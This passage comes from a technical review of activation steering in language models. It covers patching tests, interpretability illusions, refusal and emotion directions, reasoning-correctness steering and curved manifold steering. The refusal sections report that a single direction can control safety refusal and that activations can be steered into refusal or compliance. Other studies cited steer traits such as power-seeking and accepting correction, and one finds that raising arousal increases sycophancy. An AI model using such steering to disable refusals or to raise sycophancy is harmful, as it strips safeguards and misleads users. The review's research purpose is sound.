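The most direct test of a subspace is patching, which copies part of an activation from one run into another. Let h be an activation from a run without the behaviour and g be one from a matched run with it. Let Q be the projection onto a random subspace with as many dimensions as P.

| Part copied | Edited activation | Expected result if the behaviour is confined to P |
|---|---|---|
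| Whole activation | g | Full change |
| Subspace | h + P(g − h) | Same change as the whole activation |
| Complement | h + (I − P)(g − h) | No change |
| Random subspace | h + Q(g − h) | Little or no change |

A random subspace is a weak control because copying the part of an activation that lies in it hardly changes the activation. In 4,096 dimensions, a random ten-dimensional subspace holds on average only 0.24% of a vector's squared length, so copying that part would do little even if the behaviour depended on every dimension. A fairer control scales the random change to the same length as the change in the subspace being tested.

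The complement control tests whether the subspace is exclusive, but only for differences that occur between the matched runs. Strict exclusivity, reading (d) in section 1, also covers changes that don't occur between any matched runs, such as a shift along a dormant direction.

Testing a subspace on held-out tasks shows whether it represents the behaviour or only features of the examples used to find it. Maskey and colleagues trained probes to tell correct refusals from mistaken ones, and the probes were almost perfectly accurate from the first layer. But the requests for the two kinds of refusal came from different datasets with different wording, so the probes may have learned to recognise the wording. If a subspace found on algebra problems represents something as general as overthinking, it should also work on geometry problems or computer code.

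Finally, an edit may change a behaviour by damaging the model. For example, a model may stop rechecking its answers because it now produces gibberish. Researchers check for this damage by measuring coherence, accuracy on unrelated tasks, or perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model.

### Directions that predict a behaviour without causing it

A probe can predict a behaviour from anything that accompanies it, such as a side effect. The most accurate probe may not point along the direction of the behaviour's cause, even when that cause is present in the activation.

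Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is x + n, where x is 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and n is noise. The second coordinate is n. The difference-in-means direction is (1, 0), because only the first coordinate changes with the behaviour. The best probe direction is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first removes the noise and leaves x. Steering along (1, −1) also lowers the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the behaviour and may affect something else.

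The difference-in-means direction can miss a cause whose positive and negative values cancel when averaged, as in the example of hesitant text in section 1.

### When an edit uses a pathway the model does not

The usual remedy is to train the direction on the outcome itself. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a subspace until patching it changes the model's output as intended. But Makelov and colleagues showed that such a subspace can be an "interpretability illusion" that succeeds in the same way as the misleading edit in section 1. It combines a dormant direction, along which activations hardly vary on ordinary inputs, with a disconnected one, along which they differ between the two runs without affecting the output. Because of that difference, patching along the sum of the two directions changes the activation along the dormant one, which changes the output.

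Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small. When a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something to someone, the model can predict "Mary" as the next word. It relies on a signal about which name came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this signal in two places, then removed the disconnected part of each. The figures show how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means that the model has no preference on average.

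| Part copied | Feed-forward network, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Copying all of the feed-forward network's internal activations slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, but copying them along one direction cut that preference by almost half. Most of this effect disappeared after removing the direction's disconnected part, which doesn't affect the network's output. Many directions are disconnected in this way, because they can lie in a space that covers at least 2,304 of the network's 3,072 internal dimensions. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect in the same test.

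Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about how a network spreads information over many dimensions. They point out that the trained direction in the feed-forward network changed the model's prediction in only 4.2% of cases, and they regard this as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this standard is too strict, because several parts of the model contribute to the signal and no single part needs to change the answer by itself.

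The reply's main technical argument uses the three-coordinate network from section 1, where the activation is (x, 0, x) and the output is twice the second coordinate plus the third. Everyone accepts that the third axis carries the signal, so it should pass the test. But Wu and colleagues calculate that it keeps only 20% of its effect once they remove its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), so the test would reject it.

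That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading direction from the same network also keeps its full effect after rescaling. So the test can't be used to distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, because the network's output is a single number and only one direction affects that number. The test is more informative for GPT-2's feed-forward network because its output has 768 coordinates.

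A simpler check is to compare the subspace with the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. Let Δ = g − h, and let w be the gradient, which shows how fast the output changes with each coordinate. Then:

- copying the whole activation changes the output by w·Δ
- copying along a direction d changes it by (w·d)(d·Δ).

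If Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), copying the whole activation has an effect of 1. Copying only along the direction halfway between Δ and w has an effect of about 1.21, and copying the perpendicular part has an effect of about −0.21. The halfway direction has a larger effect than the whole activation only because copying along it changes the second coordinate, which the input never changes. If w = (0, 1) instead, copying the whole activation has no effect, but copying along the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Here the first coordinate is the disconnected direction and the second is the dormant one.

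Training that rewards a larger effect favours such directions. On the benchmark CausalGym, directions found by DAS typically have two to three times the effect of copying the whole activation. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions at the last step before the output in 14 models. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of maximising the effect. Earlier in the network, directions trained for the largest effect worked even where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly by changing the model's attention patterns.

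Copying a sufficient subspace should have the same effect as copying the whole activation. If the effect is larger, copying the complement will push the behaviour the other way, so the subspace is not the only part of the activation that affects the behaviour.

### Refusal

Researchers have studied the dimension of refusal more closely than that of any other behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Wang and colleagues compared safety refusals, which are responses to harmful requests, with general refusals, which are responses to harmless requests that come with an instruction to refuse. They tried subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions, each built from 200 pairs.

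Safety refusal had a steering dimensionality of 1, meaning that one direction was enough to control it. Different methods found different directions that gave similar control. For general refusal, even five dimensions did not give reliable control. In Llama, the effect of adding directions mostly levelled off at three, while in Qwen some edits made the responses incoherent. Directions found from safety refusals had little influence on general refusals.

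The two kinds of refusal may differ less than these numbers suggest, because Wang and colleagues measured them differently. For safety refusals, they compared harmful requests with harmless ones, before the model had answered. For general refusals, they compared activations at the end of finished responses, which may represent having refused rather than the decision to refuse. Measuring both at the same point would show how much of the gap remains.

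In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, questions with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9b-it, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4–0.6, or an angle of about 53° to 66°. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of unclear or impossible requests.

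Despite these angles, adding almost any of the directions had nearly the same effect. At the strengths reported for Gemma, the model refused 92–100% of the requests it should refuse and 93–100% of harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced, such as whether the model mentioned safety or said it was not human.

These percentages leave little room for differences to show. At lower steering strengths, the directions for refusals unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests also failed in Qwen-7B-Chat. Steering along it gave refusal rates of 50% and 47% on a test set built to give 50% without steering.

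A shared component would explain how different directions can act alike. Suppose each direction is an equal mix of a common part s, which controls refusal, and a perpendicular part of its own, which controls style:

r₁ = (s + t₁)/√2 and r₂ = (s + t₂)/√2

The cosine similarity between r₁ and r₂ is then 0.5, but both have equal components along s. Neither accounts for all of s, because the part of r₂ perpendicular to r₁ still has a component along s.

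The angles alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because Joad and colleagues compared ten of the 11 kinds of refusal with the same pool of harmless requests. If a₁, a₂ and b are unrelated averages, all perpendicular and of equal length, the differences a₁ − b and a₂ − b also have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both subtract b. The steering results are better evidence. Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders and found a small group of features that appeared across kinds of refusal, along with many that belonged to only one or a few. Steering with the features linked to refusal had a much stronger effect than steering with random ones.

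Mistaken refusals of harmless requests seem to span more dimensions than refusals of harmful ones. In Maskey and colleagues' experiments, the average direction for mistaken refusals had a cosine similarity of only 0.41 with the direction for harmful requests at layer 17. The direction for mistaken refusals also varied between tasks, and it took more PCA directions to capture 80% of the variance in their activations.

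### Emotion

Psychologists often map emotions on two axes, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked for these axes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. For each of 27 emotions, they averaged the activations for texts expressing that emotion and subtracted the average for neutral texts. They then applied PCA to the 27 resulting vectors and looked for combinations of components that matched the model's own ratings of the emotion words.

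In Llama, the first PCA direction alone correlated with valence at 0.89, but no single direction correlated with arousal above 0.54. Combining components raised the correlations to 0.97 for valence and 0.87 for arousal. However, with only 27 emotions, an ordinary regression on ten components would reach about 0.6 even for random ratings.

A more demanding test used 44,728 English words that people had rated for valence and arousal. The words' positions along the valence axis correlated with the valence ratings at up to 0.71, but the correlation for arousal reached only 0.23. Sun and colleagues suggest that arousal depends more on context, which isolated words lack.

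They also report that the emotions form a circle, as in a well-known psychological model. Their measure of circularity, the mean distance from the centre divided by the standard deviation of those distances, was 4.08 for Llama, 3.13 for Qwen3-8B and 2.76 for Qwen3-14B. Points scattered evenly over a disc would score about 2.8, so the evidence for a ring is reasonable in Llama but weak in the larger Qwen model.

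Steering experiments support the valence axis. On a five-point scale, steering along this axis changed the valence of generated text by +0.75 in one direction and −0.73 in the other. Steering along the arousal axis changed arousal by +0.50 and −0.16, with almost no effect on valence. But the axes are not fully separate, because steering along the valence axis in either direction also raised arousal.

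Sun and colleagues found that raising arousal made models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user. The random directions they used as a control had little effect, even those inside the valence-arousal plane. This last result is puzzling, because almost every direction in that plane has a component along the arousal axis and so should have had some effect.

Other studies find similar maps. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) reports a low-dimensional set of emotion representations that is stable across layers and carries over to eight datasets in five languages. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) finds that emotion representations form a curved set, but that a flat approximation works well. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds* finds that the layout of six emotions in Llama 3.1 8B is similar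 to their layout in human ratings.

These results do not show that emotion has exactly two dimensions in these models. Sun and colleagues fitted one axis to each of two ratings, which always gives a plane. To find the number of dimensions, they would have to add more directions and check whether control over emotion improved.

### Reasoning correctness

Correctness is more like overthinking because it also develops over a long trace. Two 2026 studies differ on whether steering can improve correctness.

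Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, describe a "correctness manifold" in the outputs of attention heads, the separate units that make up each attention layer. In practice it is defined by a flat subspace of errors, which they find as follows:

1. Generate several solutions to each problem, and keep problems with both correct and incorrect ones.
2. For one head, average its outputs over the incorrect solutions and subtract the average over the correct ones.
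3. Apply SVD to these differences, one per problem, and keep the leading directions. Let P project onto them.
4. While the model writes, measure ‖P(h − μ)‖², where h is the head's output and μ its average over correct solutions.
5. If this exceeds a threshold set from correct solutions, replace h with h − αP(h − μ), where α is at most 1.

The edit changes only what lies in the error subspace, and only when the output looks unusual. Li and colleagues applied it to a few heads chosen for how well they separated correct from incorrect solutions. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

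| Benchmark | Problems | Llama-3.1-8B, unsteered | Llama-3.1-8B, steered | Gemma-4-E4b, unsteered | Gemma-4-E4b, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 47.8 | 53.0 | 61.4 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1,319 | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.9 | 91.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 164 | 56.1 | 60.4 | 56.0 | 60.4 |
| MBPP (code) | 427 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 58.7 | 60.4 |

Steering does better in all eight comparisons, but the gains are small, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap in every case. For Llama on MATH-500, the intervals are 42.8% to 51.6% without steering and 48.6% to 57.4% with it. Overlap doesn't rule out a real gain, especially when both versions answer the same problems. Counting how many answers changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong, would be more informative.

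The choice of settings may also have raised the reported accuracy. Of six settings tried with Llama on MATH-500, two gave the reported 53.0%, and the other four gave 49.2% to 50.2%. Li and colleagues compared their method with other ways of steering, but not with steering in a random subspace of the same size, using the same trigger. Without that control, it is hard to know whether the error subspace matters or whether any small correction to unusual outputs would help.

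*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues, 2026) tests steering in a more controlled setting, using a model with 3 million parameters trained on ChainSearch. In this numbers game, the model combines six numbers to reach a target and can go back after a bad move. For example, with 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, multiplying 10 by 50 leaves a solution available (500 − 75 = 425), but multiplying 6 by 75 does not. The researchers can therefore label every step exactly, without asking another model to judge it.

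Early in the trace, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be correct. By the end, their AUROC was about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although by then the text already contains much of the evidence. Nwadike and colleagues then steered along probe directions, difference-in-means directions and directions trained to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, token, strength and number of attention heads.

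No steering method helped consistently. In the main tests on attention heads, each with 256 problems, steering never corrected more than five wrong answers. The difference-in-means direction corrected five answers and spoiled four that had been right, the trained direction corrected five and spoiled three, and a probe direction applied to all 22 heads corrected three and spoiled seven. Applying the steering more often changed more answers, but mainly for the worse. Steering did affect the model, since it changed the length of the traces and the amount of backtracking.

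These results don't refute Li and colleagues' findings, because their models were more than a thousand times larger and they edited activations only when a head's output looked unusual. But the results show that prediction can be near-perfect late in a trace even when steering gives almost no useful control. There may be no single change to the activations that makes reasoning correct, because the right next step depends on the problem. Overthinking could be easier to steer if stopping sooner requires much the same change in every problem.

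### Which behaviours respond to steering?

Testing every direction by generating new text takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict which ones are likely to work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compared possible predictors across six models and 38 datasets covering personality traits, truthfulness and safety. For each difference-in-means direction, it measured how quickly the model's preference for the intended answer grew with the steering strength.

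The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

‖r‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

In the two-group example from section 2, the averages are 10 apart and each group has a total variance of 100, so the ratio is 10²/(100 + 100), or 0.5. Across the six models, the correlation between this ratio and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. The average cosine similarity between r and the difference within each pair correlated with steerability almost as strongly, at 0.63 to 0.82.

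Part of the first correlation could be automatic, because a longer r raises the signal-to-noise ratio and, unless the experimenter rescales r, also changes the activations more at the same strength setting. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because cosine similarity ignores it. In artificial data with a known true direction, the signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely r matched that direction. The ratio may therefore predict steerability because it reflects how well the examples isolate the behaviour.

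The tests used only multiple-choice questions, so they don't show how well these measures predict changes in long reasoning traces. Bhattarai and Alhanai also used TwoNN to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the differences between pairs. The estimate was a poor predictor, with correlations of 0.16 to 0.39, and the relationship was positive for truthfulness and safety but negative for personality traits. A low intrinsic dimension is therefore not a reliable sign that a behaviour will be easy to steer.

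## Steering along a manifold and off it

The edits in section 5 move activations in straight lines or within flat subspaces. If a model represents a concept along a curve and relies on that curve, moving an activation along it should change behaviour smoothly, while moving the activation in a straight line through a region that ordinary activations don't occupy should give odd outputs.

### The test on a circle

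Imagine a model that places the twelve months evenly around a circle of radius 1 and computes their probabilities from an activation h:

P(month) ∝ exp(10 × h·c)

Here c is the month's position on the circle. An activation at January's position gives January a probability of 65%, and December and February 17% each.

The activation can move from January to July, on the opposite side of the circle, either along the circle or in a straight line. Along the circle, February becomes the most likely month, then March, and so on until July. The straight line passes through the centre, where h·c is zero for every month and each month has a probability of 1/12. January is the most likely month before the centre and July is the most likely after it, so the five months in between are never the most likely.

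A real model might do worse at the centre of the ring, because its later layers may never have processed such an activation in training. It might also perform well there, since uncertainty between two weekdays moved Llama's activations towards the centre (section 4), and activations at the centre could therefore be an ordinary result of uncertainty.

### One curve for activations and one for outputs

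In May 2026, Wurgaft and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3.1 8B with four kinds of question. Two had cyclic answers (weekdays and months) and two had answers in a sequence (letters and ages). A typical question was "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the last token's activation at layer 28, close to the output, averaged the activations for each correct answer, and drew a smooth curve through the averages.

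They then fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together. The square roots of these probabilities form a vector of length 1, and the distance between two outputs p and q is

d(p, q) = √(sum of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs with no overlap. The average outputs for the seven weekdays also form a ring, because the model gives most of the remaining probability to neighbouring days.

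Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. When Wurgaft and colleagues measured the activation distances in a straight line instead, the correlations fell to between 0.36 and 0.89. They conclude that the two curves have nearly the same geometry. But distance along a curve doesn't depend on how the curve bends, so evenly spaced points on a straight line and on a spiral would give a perfect correlation. The high correlations therefore mainly show that both curves space the answers in similar proportions.

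### Fifty points along each path

The steering experiment is stronger evidence. For up to 50 pairs of answers per task, Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 points along the curve between the two averages and 50 along the straight line between them. They replaced the model's activation with each point in turn and averaged the resulting outputs over 16 prompts.

Probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday along the curve, but jumped between non-neighbouring days along the straight line, which the researchers call teleportation. Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single answer.

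To measure how natural an output p was, they found the closest point q on the output curve and calculated

−ln(sum of √(pᵢqᵢ))

This is 0 if p and q are identical and grows as they overlap less. The table gives the total over the 50 points, averaged over pairs, so lower values mean more natural outputs.

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
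| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The straight path scores about 2.8 times as high on average, but its outputs were sometimes close to natural ones. For weekdays, its total of 0.93 over 50 points averages 0.019 per point, which corresponds to a 98% overlap with a natural output. The same calculation gives 76% for ages. The measure also treats each output separately, so a path whose output jumped from Monday's natural distribution straight to Friday's would score zero. The evidence that steering along the curve preserves the order of the days therefore comes from the plotted probabilities, not from these totals.

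Steering along the curve also changed less of the activation. It changed only the part inside a 64-dimensional PCA subspace, while straight steering replaced the whole activation and could have erased other information about the prompt. This can't explain the results for weekdays or letters, which had only 49 and 48 prompts. Their centred activations span at most 48 and 47 dimensions, so the subspace can hold all the differences between them. For ages, with 909 prompts, this difference between the methods may explain some of the gap.

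More importantly, the curve passes through the averages for the days in between, while the straight line uses only the two at the ends. A useful control would join Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday with straight segments. If that path worked as well, the benefit would come from passing through the intermediate averages, not from the curve's smoothness. This matters because single activations for weekdays form separate clusters with little between them.

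### Starting from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce those outputs. The search started from a straight line, stayed within 32 PCA directions, and used no information about the shape of the activation curve between the endpoints.

Each path was scored on how closely it followed the activation curve, with 1 for a perfect match. The resulting path scored 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24 for the straight line.

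This is good evidence that the curve affects the model's outputs, since the search could have stayed near the straight line if that had produced the right outputs. In three of the tasks, a small penalty on large changes in the activation's length could itself have pushed the path away from the centre, but the weekday search had no such penalty and still found the curve. The match for ages was much weaker, so other routes through activation space can produce similar outputs.

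The match between activations and outputs may be less surprising in a late layer, because only a few layers remain to change the activation before the model computes its probabilities. A similar match in a middle layer would be more informative about how the model reasons.

### Surfaces learned from the prompt

Two further tasks used an order that the model could not have learned in training. The researchers assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the points of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder. The prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words, each next to the previous one on the grid or cylinder. Llama learned to predict the neighbours, and its average activations formed a curved surface. Steering along one coordinate of this surface changed the predicted position in one direction and barely affected it in the other, while steering in a straight line again caused jumps.

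The method also worked on a small network trained to predict video frames of a car climbing a hill. Activations on the straight path between two car positions gave blurred or ambiguous images, while those along the curve showed the car moving steadily uphill. Distances along the activation and output curves had a correlation of 0.996, but this is weaker evidence than the images. The researchers calculated the "output" probabilities from an activation's distances to points on the activation curve, so some of the agreement is built in.

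Some activations inside a ring are natural, however. In Llama 3.1 70B, questions that added larger numbers of days made the model less certain, and the averages formed a stack of circles instead of a single circle. In the three groups with the smaller numbers, steering around a circle kept the days in order, though the model was less certain in each successive group. A curve fitted only to confident answers would leave out some natural activations.

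### Changing a mean without changing the spread

A straight path can also change something the experimenter wanted to leave alone. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so the researchers could read the model's estimates of the mean and standard deviation directly from its output.

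With the spread fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. Steering along the curve or along the straight line between its ends raised the mean, but the curve kept the spread close to 100 while the straight line greatly widened it on the way. For comparison, an equal mixture of the two end distributions has a mean of 500 and a spread of √(100² + 200²), or about 224.

Linear probes distinguished the means with an accuracy of 0.99 in the last layer. But steering in a straight line from the probe direction for a mean of 300 to the one for 700 also widened the spread. A path through the probe directions for intermediate means kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

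The straight path, which Sarfati and colleagues describe as leaving the manifold, clearly leaves the curve for a spread of 100 but may stay close to other natural activations. When the numbers in a prompt suddenly switched from a mean of 300 to 700, the model's output became much wider and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The model therefore produces wide outputs without steering when the evidence changes. Measuring the distance from the steered activations to natural ones with wider spreads would show whether the straight path is off the manifold or on a different part of a larger surface.

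Either way, straight steering changed two quantities when the aim was to change one. Similarly, an edit meant to reduce overthinking by shortening reasoning could also change the model's confidence or its tendency to correct mistakes.

### Curved steering for behavioural traits

Weekdays and means have a natural order, but most behaviours do not. Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, tested curved steering on eight behavioural traits using only examples with and without each trait. Their method relies on kernel PCA, which applies PCA to combinations of coordinates as well as to the coordinates themselves. For a point (x, y), a degree-2 version adds x², xy and y². The circle x² + y² = 1 is curved in the original coordinates but satisfies a linear equation in the new ones, so a straight step in the new space can follow a bend in the old one. The method works as follows:

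1. Map the activations into the new space and keep the leading components.
2. Subtract the average without the trait from the average with it.
3. While the model writes, map the current activation into this space and move it along that difference.
4. Convert the result back into an ordinary activation, which is possible only approximately.
5. Add back the part of the original activation that the mapping left out.

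The first four rows below give the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the trait. The last four give the increase in a trait score out of 100 that another language model assigned to free-form answers.

| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
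| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curved steering did better than straight steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions. In free-form writing it did better in three, worse in four and tied in one, and straight steering made Llama far ruder and funnier. The free-form results are more relevant to overthinking, which also appears in free-form text.

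Straight steering had very small effects on Phi's multiple-choice answers, which is odd because it raised the same model's trait scores by 61 to 90 points. The choice of steering strength may be part of the reason.

Raval and colleagues argue that curvature explains the gains. On artificial data with adjustable curvature, the two methods performed about equally at low curvature, but straight steering became much worse at high curvature. For real activations, they trained autoencoders, which compress each activation into a short code, and divided the distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the codes. Ratios well above 1 were common. But a flat set would have a ratio of 2 if its codes were half as far apart as its activations, so the ratio isn't a clean measure of curvature unless both distances are on the same scale.

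Their other evidence suggests a simpler explanation. When they divided the activations for one trait into clusters, the best straight direction differed between clusters. Curved steering can vary the direction and size of its push for each activation, which would help with separate clusters even without a curve. Comparing it with a method that picks one straight direction per cluster would distinguish the two explanations.

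### Why strong steering degrades output

Steering in a straight line usually works at low strength but produces bad text at high strength. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to validity decay, meaning that the rest of the model handles an activation less reliably the further it is from the manifold.

They measured two effects of steering using a pair of prepared answers to each prompt, one with the target trait and one without. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

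preference = ln(P₊ / P₋)

utility = ln[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.01 before steering, and 0.0006 and 0.0001 after it. Preference rises from 1.1 to 1.8, but utility falls from −3.2 to −7.3. Steering has made the answer with the trait more likely relative to the other, but has made both answers much less likely.

In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference at first changed in proportion to the steering strength m and then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell on both sides. Xu and colleagues describe both patterns with one decay factor:

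D(m) = [1 + (m − m₀)²/L]^(−p)

preference = (am + c) × D(m) + b

utility = c × D(m) + b

In the theory, m₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is on the manifold, and L and p control how quickly validity falls. m₀, L and p have separate values for positive and negative strengths, and the constants b and c differ between the two formulas. If a = 1, L = 4, p = ½ and the other constants are 0, then at strengths of 1, 2 and 10, D is 0.89, 0.71 and 0.20, and preference is 0.89, 1.41 and 1.96. As strength increases further, preference approaches 2 while validity keeps falling.

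The formulas fitted the data well, with R² above 0.95 in most cases. However, they have eight or nine adjustable constants and the curves they describe are smooth and simple, so one would expect a good fit even if the manifold had nothing to do with the decline. Xu and colleagues assume the manifold exists and do not measure any activation's distance from it. Their utility score also covers only two fixed answers, so it would fall if steering made the model write a different but sensible reply.

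A rival explanation for the damage is that adding a vector to an activation usually changes its length. The post *A geometric account of activation steering through angle* reports that concepts depend mainly on an activation's angle, while its length has a separate role, and therefore proposes controlling the two separately. Rescaling each steered activation to its original length would help show how much of the damage comes from the change in length alone.

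A better direction can also improve steering along a straight line. Xu and colleagues trained a single steering vector to increase preference while keeping both prepared answers likely. On a benchmark that combines the target concept, instruction-following and fluency into a score from 0 to 2, the vector scored 1.65 in both models, compared with 1.06 and 1.00 for the difference-in-means direction. A poor direction therefore caused much of the shortfall.

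### Basins that pull activations back

Moderate steering often pushes activations off the manifold but usually still produces acceptable text, perhaps because the model corrects errors internally. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that a model's layers tend to move disturbed activations back towards ordinary ones.

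They took an activation x and a perpendicular direction u of length 1, and rotated x towards u:

x(θ) = x cos θ + ‖x‖u sin θ

Every point on this circle has the same length as x. They sent the points through several layers and measured how fast the result changed with θ. The layers squeeze nearby activations together where the change is slow and pull them apart where it is fast. A basin is a region of slow change surrounded by fast change.

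In Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, natural activations lay in basins, and a barrier of fast change usually separated two natural activations. Random points with the same mean and covariance also lay in slow regions, but without such barriers between them. The layers tended to shrink the random points and moderately lengthen natural activations. A threshold on this change in length separated the two, with an AUROC of up to 0.965 in Qwen and 0.997 in OLMo. Natural activations must therefore have structure that PCA misses. As the random points passed through more layers, their change in length became more like that of natural activations, which is the main evidence for error correction.

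Some of these tests removed all the preceding text except a start marker, so they left out most of what attention normally does. The steering experiments are more direct. Llama 3 8B Instruct had one basin for refusing and another for complying. Moving the first token's activation into the refusal basin at the start of a reply made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue. This was shown on only a few prompts, so we don't know how often it works.

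A larger test steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese along the same straight direction, varying only the strength. One version used a fixed strength tuned on separate examples, and another adjusted the strength for each activation so that the steered activation landed at the bottom of a basin. The table gives the percentage of next tokens in each category when the model picks its most likely token. The remaining tokens belonged to no particular language.

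| Method | Chinese, Wikipedia | Other language, Wikipedia | Chinese, other web text | Other language, other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned strength | 59.2 | 17.2 | 58.6 | 18.7 |
| Tuned fixed strength | 68.1 | 11.2 | 74.8 | 8.2 |
| Strength adjusted to the basin | 69.1 | 10.6 | 77.9 | 6.6 |
| Best possible strength for each token | 79.1 | 4.4 | 82.4 | 3.9 |

Adjusting the strength to the basin gave a small but consistent improvement over a tuned fixed strength. Steering did not need a curved path, probably because the aim was to reach Chinese, not to pass through a series of languages. Basins may also explain teleportation. If an activation crosses from Monday's basin into Friday's, the answer will change abruptly, even if the final step is small.

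### When a behaviour has no known order

Steering along a curve has worked most clearly for variables whose order the researchers already knew, such as weekdays. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* acknowledges that straight steering works when a concept lies on a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues say that their method remains untested on more abstract behaviours such as refusal and sycophancy. The weekday results show that some concepts lie on curves the model uses, but not that overthinking is one of them.

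The usual method can't define a curve from only two groups, such as overthinking and concise traces, because infinitely many curves pass through the two averages. The researcher would need intermediate levels of overthinking, measured, for example, by the number of times a model has rechecked a correct answer. Even then, a smooth arc could reflect the length of the trace or the gradual drift of activations, for the reasons in section 4.

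In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) learn paths from the activations without labelled averages or a prescribed order. Their method reliably reached the target answer in four arithmetic tasks, and when there were few possible answers, its outputs along the path were more natural than those of other methods. The answers in all four tasks have an order, so the results don't show how the method would perform on a trait without one.

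How much the path matters also depends on the goal. In the weekday experiment, the straight and curved paths started and ended at the same averages, so they differed mainly in between. An engineer who wants to switch a behaviour off may need only a good endpoint, but the path matters for a controlled, partial reduction, such as removing two checks while keeping the first.

In their 2025 work on overthinking, Huang and colleagues also use the name "manifold steering", but for a different method. They project a steering direction onto a flat subspace found with PCA and move activations in a straight line along the projected direction. A straight line between two points in a flat subspace stays within it, so there is no curved route to compare with a shortcut. The May 2026 results are therefore not evidence for or against the 2025 method.

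## The 2025 claim that overthinking lies on a low-dimensional manifold

In a paper presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, Huang and colleagues concluded that overthinking is "tied to a low-dimensional manifold", and that ordinary steering directions work poorly because part of each direction points outside it. Others have repeated this conclusion as established fact, including *Don't Overthink It*, a survey of efficient reasoning models published in August 2025. Huang and colleagues' experiments provide better evidence that their steering method works than that this explanation of why it works is correct.

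### Two groups of questions

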